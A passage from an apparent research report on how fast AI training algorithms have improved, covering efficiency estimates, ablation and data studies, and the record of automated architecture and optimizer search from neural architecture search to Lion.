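Estimates from real data can be much worse. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, in a year. The group's trend lines for ten overlapping ranges of ability gave improvements of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold.

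Scher's catch-up estimates of 16 and 60 times a year come from this method. He used compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The 16 is the median across ability levels. The 60 is an average weighted by Scher's judgment, partly to favor levels where many models define the line. Rates at individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year.

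Scher also removed models one at a time. At one low level, where only three models defined the line, the estimate was 70 times a year. Depending on which model he removed, it fell to 1.2 or rose to 10 million. At a level with eight models, the estimate was 9 times a year and varied much less, from 8 to 33.

One critic argued that the high figures came from a few inefficient reference models, mainly Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, whose efficiency was unusually easy for later developers to improve on. The critic suggested reporting separate rates for catching up with inefficient and efficient models. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 times a year and the median stayed at 16. The critic then withdrew the claim that these models explained the high figures, but still considered the method unreliable because it gave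 such a wide range of answers.

Other objections still apply after the rerun. Later developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks, and test questions may have leaked into newer training data. Even so, Scher and the critic made similar predictions. For the year from September 2025, Scher predicted that the compute needed to reach one particular level of ability would fall 20-fold, and the critic predicted about 13-fold. Scher's overall estimate for catching up is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

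Scher's figure also measures the gain in only one of two directions. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) distinguishes the extra compute that 2020 algorithms would need to match 2024 performance from the compute that 2024 algorithms save when matching 2020 performance. The two are equal only if the gain is the same at every scale. Catch-up studies measure the saving, whereas frontier efficiency concerns the extra compute.

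### Why post-training is poorly measured

Most of these estimates concern pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers then use post-training to make the model more useful, for example by rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics problems. Much of the ability of reasoning models comes from post-training.

Companies publish little about how much compute post-training takes, so outsiders usually count only pre-training compute, but test scores reflect both stages. If a developer uses 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and the same again for post-training, this method counts only half the compute, and the model's algorithms look twice as efficient as they are. Scher believes that post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the great majority of the models in his data, but Grok 4 is a known exception.

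Reasoning models cause a further problem because they can work longer on each answer. So a developer can replace some training compute with extra compute every time someone uses the model. A comparison based only on training compute counts the whole improvement as a gain in training efficiency.

The few figures for post-training itself are rough. The individual methods that Davidson and colleagues studied were usually worth 5 to 30 times more training compute. Another Epoch AI analysis estimated that the first reasoning models gained about 10-fold on tests of science and mathematics. Single gains like these don't give a yearly rate unless one also knows how often they occur. Anthropic's safety policy uses a rate of 3 times a year, which the company calls an informal estimate and doesn't explain.

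### A best guess, and the comparison with compute

The main estimates, converted to yearly factors, are as follows.

| Source | What it covers | Estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
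| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Language models, many benchmarks | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Scher | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's Ho | All training, including post-training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The ranges in the last two rows are 80% intervals based on judgment, and Ho says his best guess might change from one day to the next. He thinks progress of several times a year is likely because different methods all suggest it, which he doubts is a coincidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, since several of the studies use the same databases and share the problem that Whitfill identified. Ho also finds his own figure suspicious, because at 10 times a year, the six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a million-fold gain, although the two designs are not very different. He suspects that, besides better data, a few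 inventions whose benefits grow with scale explain much of the gain.

Compute contributed more than algorithms if training efficiency improved 3-fold a year, but less if it improved 10-fold. The next table combines several rates of efficiency improvement with 4.1-fold annual growth in training compute, the figure for notable models.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Share from algorithms |
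|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 4.5 times | 6% |
| 2 times | 8 times | 33% |
| 3 times | 12 times | 44% |
| 10 times | 41 times | 62% |
| 50 times | 205 times | 73% |

Ho and colleagues found that pre-training algorithms improved by a factor of less than 4.1 a year up to 2023, which would mean compute contributed more. Algorithms contributed more if Ho's later, higher best guess is right, which includes post-training. The balance may also have shifted, since Ho wrote in early 2026 that abilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

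More recent figures measure a different quantity, companies' spending on compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that this spending is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include more than training runs, so they can't replace the 4.1 in the table.

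### The falling price of running models

The price of using AI has fallen faster than most estimates of training efficiency suggest. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen at very different rates in different cases. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score less than 18 months later for 0.04 cents a question, a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year. Earlier estimates also vary widely. Epoch AI's *LLM inference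 price trends* found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, and 40-fold a year for GPT-4's level on science questions. *The Price of Progress* cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold a year on another.

Price is also a less direct measure of algorithmic progress than a count of training operations, because it reflects cheaper chips, competition between sellers and the use of small models distilled from large ones. *The Price of Progress* divided out hardware and competition to get its factor of about 3 for algorithms. The 13-fold figure has no such breakdown, so forecasters should not use it as the rate at which training becomes more efficient.

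The 13-fold figure is also an average over an uneven decline. On some tests, costs stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, a Turkish news report on the study. Across the five benchmarks, the fall slowed from 66% a quarter at first to 32% two years later, or from about 75-fold to about 5-fold a year. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the data begin in 2023 and that Epoch AI extrapolated the earlier part of its five-year chart.

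## Whether the gains came from a few inventions or many

The trend lines show how fast training became more efficient, but not which inventions were responsible. A search program could probably extend a long series of small improvements, but it would have more trouble finding a few rare inventions, which might help only in very large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for language models by rebuilding older methods and measuring them against newer ones.

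### Removing improvements one at a time

The first experiments were ablations, which replace one part of a working system to see how much worse it gets. They used a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3 with each older part swapped in.

| Newer part | What the part does | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | 1.87 times |
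| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.67 times |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Tells the network the order of the tokens | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms the signal inside each layer | 1.17 times |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Shrink the adjustments as training goes on | Less than 1.05 times |

If the gains from separate inventions were independent, they would multiply, but the combined gains were smaller than that. When Gundlach and colleagues put four older parts back into a model at once, multiplying the separately measured gains predicted a gap of 3.55 times, and the measured gap was 1.33 times. For the whole step from a pre-transformer network to a modern transformer, the prediction was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times. They compare testing an old part in a modern model to putting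 a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would do worse there than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The size of the shortfall depends on the method, however. Using individual training curves instead of fitted ones changes the 1.33 to 2.7 and the 7.9 to 5.9.

Gundlach and colleagues then included rough figures from other papers for three things they hadn't tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined factor was about 76, which is 290 times too small to explain the trend.

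### Why a steeper curve makes the gain grow

To look for the missing gain, they trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) with 1.6 to 20.5 million. LSTMs were a leading design for language models before the transformer. They read text one token at a time and keep a running memory of it.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extending both curves to the compute of notable models in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

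The gain grows because the two scaling curves have different slopes. With a floor of 1.9, the fitted curves are

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Suppose an LSTM trained with compute C has the same loss as a transformer trained with compute C′. Then

86.2 × C′^(−0.093) = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (86.2/39.7)^(1/0.093) × C^(0.067/0.093) ≈ 4,200 × C^0.72

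The compute-equivalent gain is therefore

f(C) = C/C′ ≈ C^0.28 / 4,200

Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.28, or 1.9. If the two exponents were equal, the power of C would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale. The published exponents are rounded, so the values below are approximate.

| LSTM compute (FLOP) | Transformer compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
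|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 7 times |
| 10^18 | 3.9 × 10^16 | 26 times |
| 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 94 times |
| 10^22 | 3.0 × 10^19 | 340 times |

The transformer with older parts had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the improvements to transformers after 2017 as a constant gain.

### Two changes that explain most of the total

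The second scale-dependent improvement corrected how developers divide their compute between parameters and text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any increase into parameters. Under their recommendation, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute.

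Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from this correction. It gives almost no gain at 10^18 or 10^19 FLOP, 1.2 times at 10^20, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10^22, and about 18 times at 10^24. The formula assumes that developers followed the older advice, which is uncertain for many models.

At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, the gains since 2012 break down as follows.

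| Change | Gain | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total gain is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate it was meant to explain, and works out to about 2.1-fold a year. The gain also depends heavily on scale. At 10^16 FLOP, it might be only 20-fold over the whole period, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

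A trend line can make this kind of gain look like a stream of inventions. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes imagines that developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing except the amount of compute. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold by 2025, a comparison with LSTMs would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms even though nobody had improved them during that time. One commenter doubts that Ho and colleagues made this error, since their data include models of different dates and sizes. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should show no progress. But dates and compute rise together so closely in those data that the fit can't separate their effects well.

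The choice of reference method also matters for forecasts that use effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. A forecaster who measures progress against an old method may therefore predict rapid algorithmic gains that developers using current methods won't notice.

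### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

The weakest part of the study is the extrapolation. The LSTM runs stopped at around 10^17 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extend the trend to about 100,000 times more compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested what would happen if the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller. The estimated total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times when they held the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million times when they held the coefficients fixed instead. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in these tests, so that conclusion is much firmer than the estimate of the total.

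The estimate of the total gain has already changed once. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* quotes a 6,930-fold gain from the 2025 version of the study, about twice the revised figure. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, had attributed 91% of the gain to the two main changes, but that figure was for the larger training runs of 2025.

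The result also depends on the choice of LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain one-layer LSTM because they wanted a design typical of the years before transformers. They concede that researchers have spent far more effort learning to scale transformers, and that better settings might narrow the gap. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), a redesigned LSTM reached a lower loss than transformers at every compute budget in the comparison. This suggests that networks that read one token at a time need not have the plain LSTM's shallow slope, though it doesn't undo the historical gain from transformers.

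The study leaves out post-training and has no experiments on data. Its models saw just 128 tokens at a time, so it can't measure methods that help with long documents. A commenter on Byrnes's essay listed many techniques from recent Chinese models that the ablations omit, and put the number of innovations in the field at more than 40. A co-author replied that the study was meant to explain progress up to 2023 and that those techniques came later.

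Mixture of experts may be the most important omission within the study's own subject. Gundlach and colleagues assumed its advantage was a constant factor of 2, a figure they took from earlier papers. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) gives a scaling law in which the advantage grows with compute. It predicts an advantage of more than 7 times at 10^22 FLOP for a model that activates about 3% of its parameters. If that is right, even more of the progress depends on scale than the study found.

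### Better data as the explanation

Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture and training setup. Millidge attributes the improvement almost entirely to a larger dataset aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge also points to Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-labelled data and each had revenue of around $1 billion. He admits that he offers no detailed evidence, and proposes testing the claim by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

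Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a small version of that test. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one helped as much as using 12.0 times the compute. Switching from the recipe for GPT-2 to the one for OLMo-2, an open model, helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The average yearly gain was 1.51 times from datasets and 1.24 times from recipes.

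Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because the sum of a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the newest recipe and dataset together improved efficiency 15-fold over six years (1.57-fold a year), whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 44-fold (12.0 × 3.7). As in the ablations, gains measured separately overstate the combined gain.

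This result is compatible with the Gundlach study, since Patel and Han started in 2019, when the transformer was already standard. The two studies also use different measures. Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold estimate concerns loss on fixed collections of text. Better training data may hardly affect that loss, but it affects benchmark scores more. So Millidge's explanation could account for much of the faster progress on benchmarks without explaining the 6.5-fold gap in the reconstruction. The Gundlach co-author who joined the LessWrong discussion said the paper doesn't claim that data explains the gap.

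Anson Ho of Epoch AI suspects that better data and methods that need scale both matter, but he doubts that either explanation fully fits the evidence. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very rapid progress. But recent gains made without much extra training compute are easier to explain by better data than by methods that need scale.

The value of a data improvement can also change with scale. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared models trained on a 670-million-token sample of unfiltered web text with models trained on five filtered versions of it. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on it after training on the same text many times. They estimate that for a full web collection of 240 trillion tokens, this reversal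 might not come until about 10^30 FLOP, at least a thousand times more than today's training runs. Filtering is therefore still worthwhile at current scales, though a small experiment may not measure its benefit accurately.

### Byrnes's five kinds of progress

Byrnes divides progress in language models into five kinds, only some of which can grow exponentially for long.

| Kind | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
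|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Architecture, optimizer, tokenizer | Under 10 times since 2018, apart from the transformer itself |
| Longer context | Methods that save memory on long documents | Very important, but not quantified |
| Optimization for particular hardware | Faster code, lower numerical precision | Perhaps 3 to 20 times for a given setup, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, distillation, filtering | Important, but not quantified |
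| Changes that efficiency doesn't capture | Training on human feedback, reasoning, images | Not quantified |

A tenfold gain in the core algorithm since 2018 is only about 30% a year. Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small program for training a model that matches GPT-2's performance. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, and training with nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests this reduction could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimization and 8 from data. He chose these factors to show that his account is plausible, so the fact that they multiply to the total is not evidence for any one of them. Byrnes has never trained a language model and says he wrote the essay quickly.

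Commenters disputed two of the boundaries. One argued that reasoning training belongs with efficiency, because it lets a smaller model match a larger one that lacks it. Another pointed out that large training runs used 30% of their chips' theoretical speed in 2019 and 39% in 2025, so most hardware optimization has gone into preventing losses as clusters grew. Byrnes accepted the second point. Hardware optimization takes many engineers, and automated researchers could help with it, but it would appear in forecasts as growth in compute.

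### What an automated search could miss

Suppose a search tests candidates separately and finds 24 improvements of 10% each. If they were independent, together they could produce about a tenfold gain. But the four transformer parts kept only about 22% of their predicted gain, measured in logarithms. At that rate, the 24 improvements would produce a 1.7-fold gain. At the 67% kept in the full comparison with the LSTM, they would produce a 4.7-fold gain.

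A search can avoid this miscounting by testing each candidate on top of the improvements it has already adopted. The measured gains then multiply, but if candidates overlap, later ones add less.

Small tests can also miss the improvements that matter most. Rebalancing parameters and text made almost no difference at 10^19 FLOP, so a search limited to smaller runs would have given no reason to prefer it. Byrnes thinks the correction took until 2022 partly for this reason and partly because the large experiments that revealed it were expensive. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods may do worse than existing ones in small models but better in large ones. A search that keeps only the best performers in small tests would discard these methods.

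The transformer is a counterexample. Even at 10^16 FLOP, it was about seven times as efficient as the LSTM, so researchers could have found it with a small-scale test, though they would have greatly underestimated its value.

Other improvements help less in large models than in small tests. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten optimizers and found that the advantage of the best ones over AdamW fell from 1.4 times in models with 100 million parameters to 1.1 times in models with 1.2 billion. A search that relies on small tests could therefore reject valuable methods and keep ones whose advantage shrinks in larger models. Testing at several sizes helps with both problems but uses more experiment compute.

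Automated search may work better for improving training data than for improving architecture. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who observed that many past data improvements look like ones automated researchers could find by training on different data and comparing the results. But Patel and Han caution that most of the datasets they tested are selections from the same web crawl, and that developers can improve a fixed stock of text only so far.

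### Two readings for a world with fixed compute

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) shows that even if most past gains depended on growing compute, that history could support the conclusion that algorithmic progress would not slow sharply once compute stopped growing. Forethought is a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI.

On the pessimistic reading, past progress at fixed compute was slower than forecasters thought, so future progress at fixed compute will be too. Using the first version of the Gundlach study, Forethought calculates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 when compute grows as it actually did, but only 155-fold when compute is held at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 in the second. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer, so progress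 at fixed compute would be much slower without another invention of that kind.

On the optimistic reading, each level of compute opens a new pool of possible algorithms. Researchers have explored the pool for small models thoroughly but have barely begun on the pools for larger runs. If companies scaled up to 10^32 FLOP and then stopped, automated researchers might find many methods that were useless or undetectable at 10^27 FLOP. The past rate of progress at fixed compute would then be a poor guide to future progress. Better methods might also be easier to recognize, since a large advantage shows even when the implementation is poor. Forethought's example is that even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale.

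Measurements support the pessimistic reading, although they come from very small models. The optimistic reading depends on what the unexplored pools contain, which nobody has measured, and it applies mainly after another large increase in compute. The pessimistic reading is therefore the better starting point for a search that begins now with roughly today's chips. It is less certain for post-training, because Forethought suspects that reasoning training depends strongly on scale, since a model must sometimes succeed before a developer can reward its successes. Forethought knows of no clean measurement of this effect.

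Forethought also concludes that if most improvements need scale, a legal cap on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than a steady 3-fold yearly gain implies. Governments would then have less reason to restrict algorithm research as well. But if compute kept growing, restrictions on research would be less likely to work, because larger experiments would make the missing improvements easier to find.

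## Architecture and program search before language models

Researchers began automating the search for better algorithms years before language models could write useful code. From 2016 to 2023, researchers mostly at Google ran automated searches for better network designs, learning algorithms and optimizers. This early work is the main historical evidence on how large the gains from automated search are and whether they hold in large models.

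### The three parts of a search system

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides an architecture search system into a search space, a search method and an evaluation method.

The search space is the set of candidates the program can propose. Designing a whole network involved too many choices, so researchers usually had the program design one small block, called a cell, and then stacked copies of it in a fixed pattern. In one common space for language tasks, a cell has eight positions, and for each one the program chooses which earlier position supplies the input and which of four functions to apply. That gives 8! × 4^8, or about 2.6 billion, possible cells.

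The search strategy decides which candidates to try. The simplest is random choice. In reinforcement learning, a second network writes the designs, and training makes it more likely to repeat choices that scored well. Evolution keeps a population of candidates, copies a good one with a random change and discards the oldest. In gradient-based relaxation, of which DARTS is a well-known example, the network computes every option and adds up the weighted results instead of choosing one. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, and the program finally keeps the option with the largest weight.

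The evaluation method estimates how good a candidate is. Training every candidate fully is reliable but slow, while faster methods give noisier estimates. For small language models, Li and Talwalkar put the time for full training at 12 hours per candidate on one graphics processor (GPU). Stopping weak candidates early cut this to 9 minutes. Weight sharing trains a single set of parameters for all candidates and scores each one with the parameters it uses, which cut the time to about 12 seconds.

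### Zoph and Le's neural architecture search

The approach became popular after Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used it to design an image classifier. A small "controller" network generated each design as a list of settings, such as the size and number of filters in each layer and which earlier layers fed into it. They trained each design on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny images in ten classes, and used the design's accuracy on held-out images to train the controller. They tried 12,800 designs, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), this took three to four weeks, or roughly 17,000 to 22,000 GPU-days.

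The final network misclassified 3.65% of the test pictures, down from 4.47% before Zoph and Le widened every layer by hand. A similar human-designed network misclassified 3.74%. Another human design, using a technique that Zoph and Le did not use, misclassified 3.46%.

They also searched for a recurrent cell, the repeating unit in LSTMs and similar networks. On Penn Treebank, a small text collection, the best cell lowered the record perplexity from 66.0 to 62.4. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss fell from 4.19 to 4.13. A year later researchers introduced the transformer. The search could not have found it, because every candidate in its search space for language was a recurrent cell.

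### How well random search did

Later methods used far less compute. DARTS took about 5 GPU-days on CIFAR-10, while two earlier systems had taken 2,000 and 3,150. Li and Talwalkar then tested how much the elaborate search strategies contributed by keeping DARTS's search space and replacing its strategy with random choice. At each training step, they updated the parameters shared across designs using one randomly chosen design. They then used those parameters to score thousands of random designs and retrained the best from scratch.

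| Method | Perplexity on Penn Treebank | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random search as DARTS's developers ran it (8 and 24 designs) | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping (over 300 and 700 designs) | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| DARTS | 55.7 | 2.76% |

Random search had looked poor in earlier papers largely because researchers had given it few tries. With weight sharing, it roughly matched DARTS. The remaining differences are no larger than those between repeated runs of one method, since a second run of random search with weight sharing on Penn Treebank reached a perplexity of 56.5 (lower is better). A recurrent network designed by people still did better than all of them, at 54.4.

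If random choice works about as well as a sophisticated strategy, most of the gain must come from the other two parts of the system. Evaluating candidates with little compute explains some of it, and the search space probably explains much of the rest. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) note in *AutoML-Zero* that researchers had built the existing spaces to be dense with good solutions. In effect, people had already done much of the designing when they chose the building blocks. But strategy sometimes mattered. Zoph and Le's trained controller clearly beat random search in a different space, with much longer training for each candidate.

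### AutoML-Zero

Real and colleagues removed most of this human help. Each candidate was a complete learning algorithm, written as a program with separate functions for setting up the memory, making a prediction and learning from the correct answer. The programs were built from 65 basic mathematical operations, with no ready-made network layers or derivatives. The evolutionary search started from empty programs.

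Good programs in this space are extremely rare. Even for fitting a straight line, only about one random program in 10 million matched a standard method, and on another simple task only one in a trillion did. In an easier version of the space, limited to the operations a small neural network needs, evolution rediscovered backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each parameter should change. This happened only when Real and colleagues scored each program on many tasks. When they used a single task, the winning program had the correct weights written into its code and learned nothing.

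In the main experiment, the best evolved program classified 84.1% of pictures correctly when choosing between two CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 82.2% for a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent. The search used about 10,000 processor cores for around five days. Each core could test thousands of programs a second, so the search could have covered about 10 trillion programs or more. The result is impressive for a search that started from nothing, but the evolved program was far behind the best image classifiers, partly because the search space could not express convolution, their central operation.

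### The Evolved Transformer and Primer

Other searches started from the best human design. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Le and Liang, 2019) filled its initial population with copies of the transformer and tested changes to it on English–German translation, giving more compute to promising candidates. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of that search at up to $150,000. A gradient-based search cost about $1,250 and did slightly better in three of four runs.

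*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) searched among lower-level operations, such as adding, squaring and multiplying matrices. The search had to start from the transformer because 78% of random programs of the same length broke down within five minutes of training. It tested about 25,000 candidates for an average of 1.1 hours each on one of Google's TPU chips, or about 1,200 chip-days in all.

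Two changes produced most of Primer's gain. One squared the output of ReLU, a function inside each layer that replaces negative numbers with zero. The other added a small convolution, which mixes information from neighboring tokens, to the attention mechanism, the part of the network that determines which earlier tokens to use. Among the other changes, widening the middle of each feed-forward block helped a lot in small models but less in larger ones, sharing some parameters within the attention mechanism generally made results worse, and multiplying some of the network's internal values by −1.12 made no real difference. A transformer with only the two main changes did about as well as the full Primer design.

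With 537 million parameters, Primer needed 4.2 times less compute to match Google's original T5 design, and 2 times less to match a transformer that already included several improvements made since 2017. So and colleagues also warn that comparing models at a fixed size can exaggerate the gain, because training the older model for too long makes it look less efficient. When they chose the best model size for each compute budget, the scaling curves were roughly parallel, so Primer's compute-equivalent gain was about the same at every scale they tested.

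The Evolved Transformer was 1.23 times as efficient as the original transformer on ordinary language modelling, while the version improved by humans was 1.33 times as efficient. This test is somewhat unfair to the Evolved Transformer, which came from a search on translation.

### The Lion optimizer

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes an evolutionary search for an optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training. The search started from AdamW, the usual choice, and used about 3,000 TPU-days, testing each candidate for up to 20 minutes on a small task. As a check, the researchers also tried 2 million random programs, and all were clearly worse than AdamW.

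Many of the winning programs were too specialized for these tasks, so Chen and colleagues retested the best on tasks 10 and then 100 times larger. They also simplified the chosen program by hand, removing operations that made no difference. The result, Lion, has three steps:

u = sign(0.9 × m + 0.1 × g)

w ← w − η × (u + λ × w)

m ← 0.99 × m + 0.01 × g

Here w is a parameter, g is its gradient (how the loss changes as w changes), and m is a running average of past gradients. The learning rate η sets the size of each step, and λ shrinks the parameters slightly. Because Lion uses only the sign of the average, u is +1, −1 or, rarely, 0. Lion saves memory by storing one running average per parameter, where AdamW stores two.

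Lion matched AdamW with up to 5 times less pre-training compute on image classification and up to 2 times less on small language datasets. For language models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters trained on a much larger and cleaner dataset, it achieved no better perplexity than Adafactor, a standard memory-saving optimizer. Lion scored slightly higher on question-answering and writing tests, but Chen and colleagues consider perplexity arguably more reliable. The compute-equivalent gain was therefore close to 1 for large-scale pre-training, the setting that matters most to forecasts. Google did adopt Lion for a system that predicts clicks on search ads.

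### Why little of this reached large language models

Little from these searches appears in the standard recipe for large language models. Of the newer transformer parts that Gundlach and colleagues tested, only SwiGLU has a clear link to automated search. It uses the activation function Swish, which So and colleagues trace to a 2017 paper on searching for activation functions. SwiGLU as a whole gave a 1.17-fold gain, and humans invented its other main component. Individual companies may use other discoveries from these searches. Automated search had more influence on image classifiers, including EfficientNet.

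One reason is that people kept improving the baseline. On a log scale, half of Primer's advantage over T5 disappeared when the baseline included improvements that researchers had already made by hand. A developer who adopts a new part also has to retune the training run. For example, Lion needs a lower learning rate than AdamW. A twofold gain in a small model may not seem worth the risk in an expensive run.

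The search spaces also left out the changes that turned out to matter most. Primer's candidates all had 32 to 38 million parameters and trained on the same text, so the search could not have found the gains from changing the balance between parameters and training text or from improving the data. Changing one operation at a time is also unlikely to turn a recurrent network into a transformer.

A third reason is that much of the research used small image datasets and Penn Treebank, where a better score is weak evidence about large language models. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers, still treats it as an open question whether rules found on small tasks work in full-scale training.

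### What the record implies for today's systems

As a starting estimate, a search using a few thousand chip-days might find up to a roughly twofold improvement over a strong baseline, and part of that may vanish in large models. If language-model developers had adopted Primer in full and gained nothing from the Evolved Transformer or Lion, they would have made a twofold gain over the four years from 2019 to 2023, or 1.19-fold a year. On a log scale, that is about a sixth of the pace of 3-fold annual progress.

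This estimate covers a few projects by small teams, and a company running hundreds of searches might have achieved more. But the costs don't suggest that more searching of the same kind would have brought proportional gains. The easily searched spaces contained mostly variations on known designs, and almost nothing in the more open spaces worked.

Language models change that trade-off. They can write free-form code, and their proposals work far more often than random edits do because they have learned from the research literature. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested a language model on 17 tasks, including image classification, medical signals and physics simulations. The model first designed a network for each task, using at most 160 trial runs. This network beat the best published result in the comparison on 10 tasks. The model then wrote a search space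 around its own design, and a conventional evolutionary search explored that space with up to 160 more runs. The full system had the best result on 11 tasks.

The model's own proposals improved quickly and then levelled off, and the evolutionary search often improved on them. It cut the error from 45.1% to 38.7% on one task, classifying distorted images, but did not help on two others. Most of the headline results come from single runs with networks small enough for one older GPU, and many of the tasks have attracted far less human effort than language modelling. The results are therefore weak evidence about improving a frontier model.

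A language model's training on the literature could also keep its candidates close to published ideas, much as starting from the transformer did for Primer. And although a language model can write the search space, someone still has to check whether the winner of a small test works in a large model. A control like Li and Talwalkar's would be to ask the same language model for many independent proposals and evaluate them with the same test budget, which would show how much a more elaborate search adds.

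## Search in which language models write the candidates

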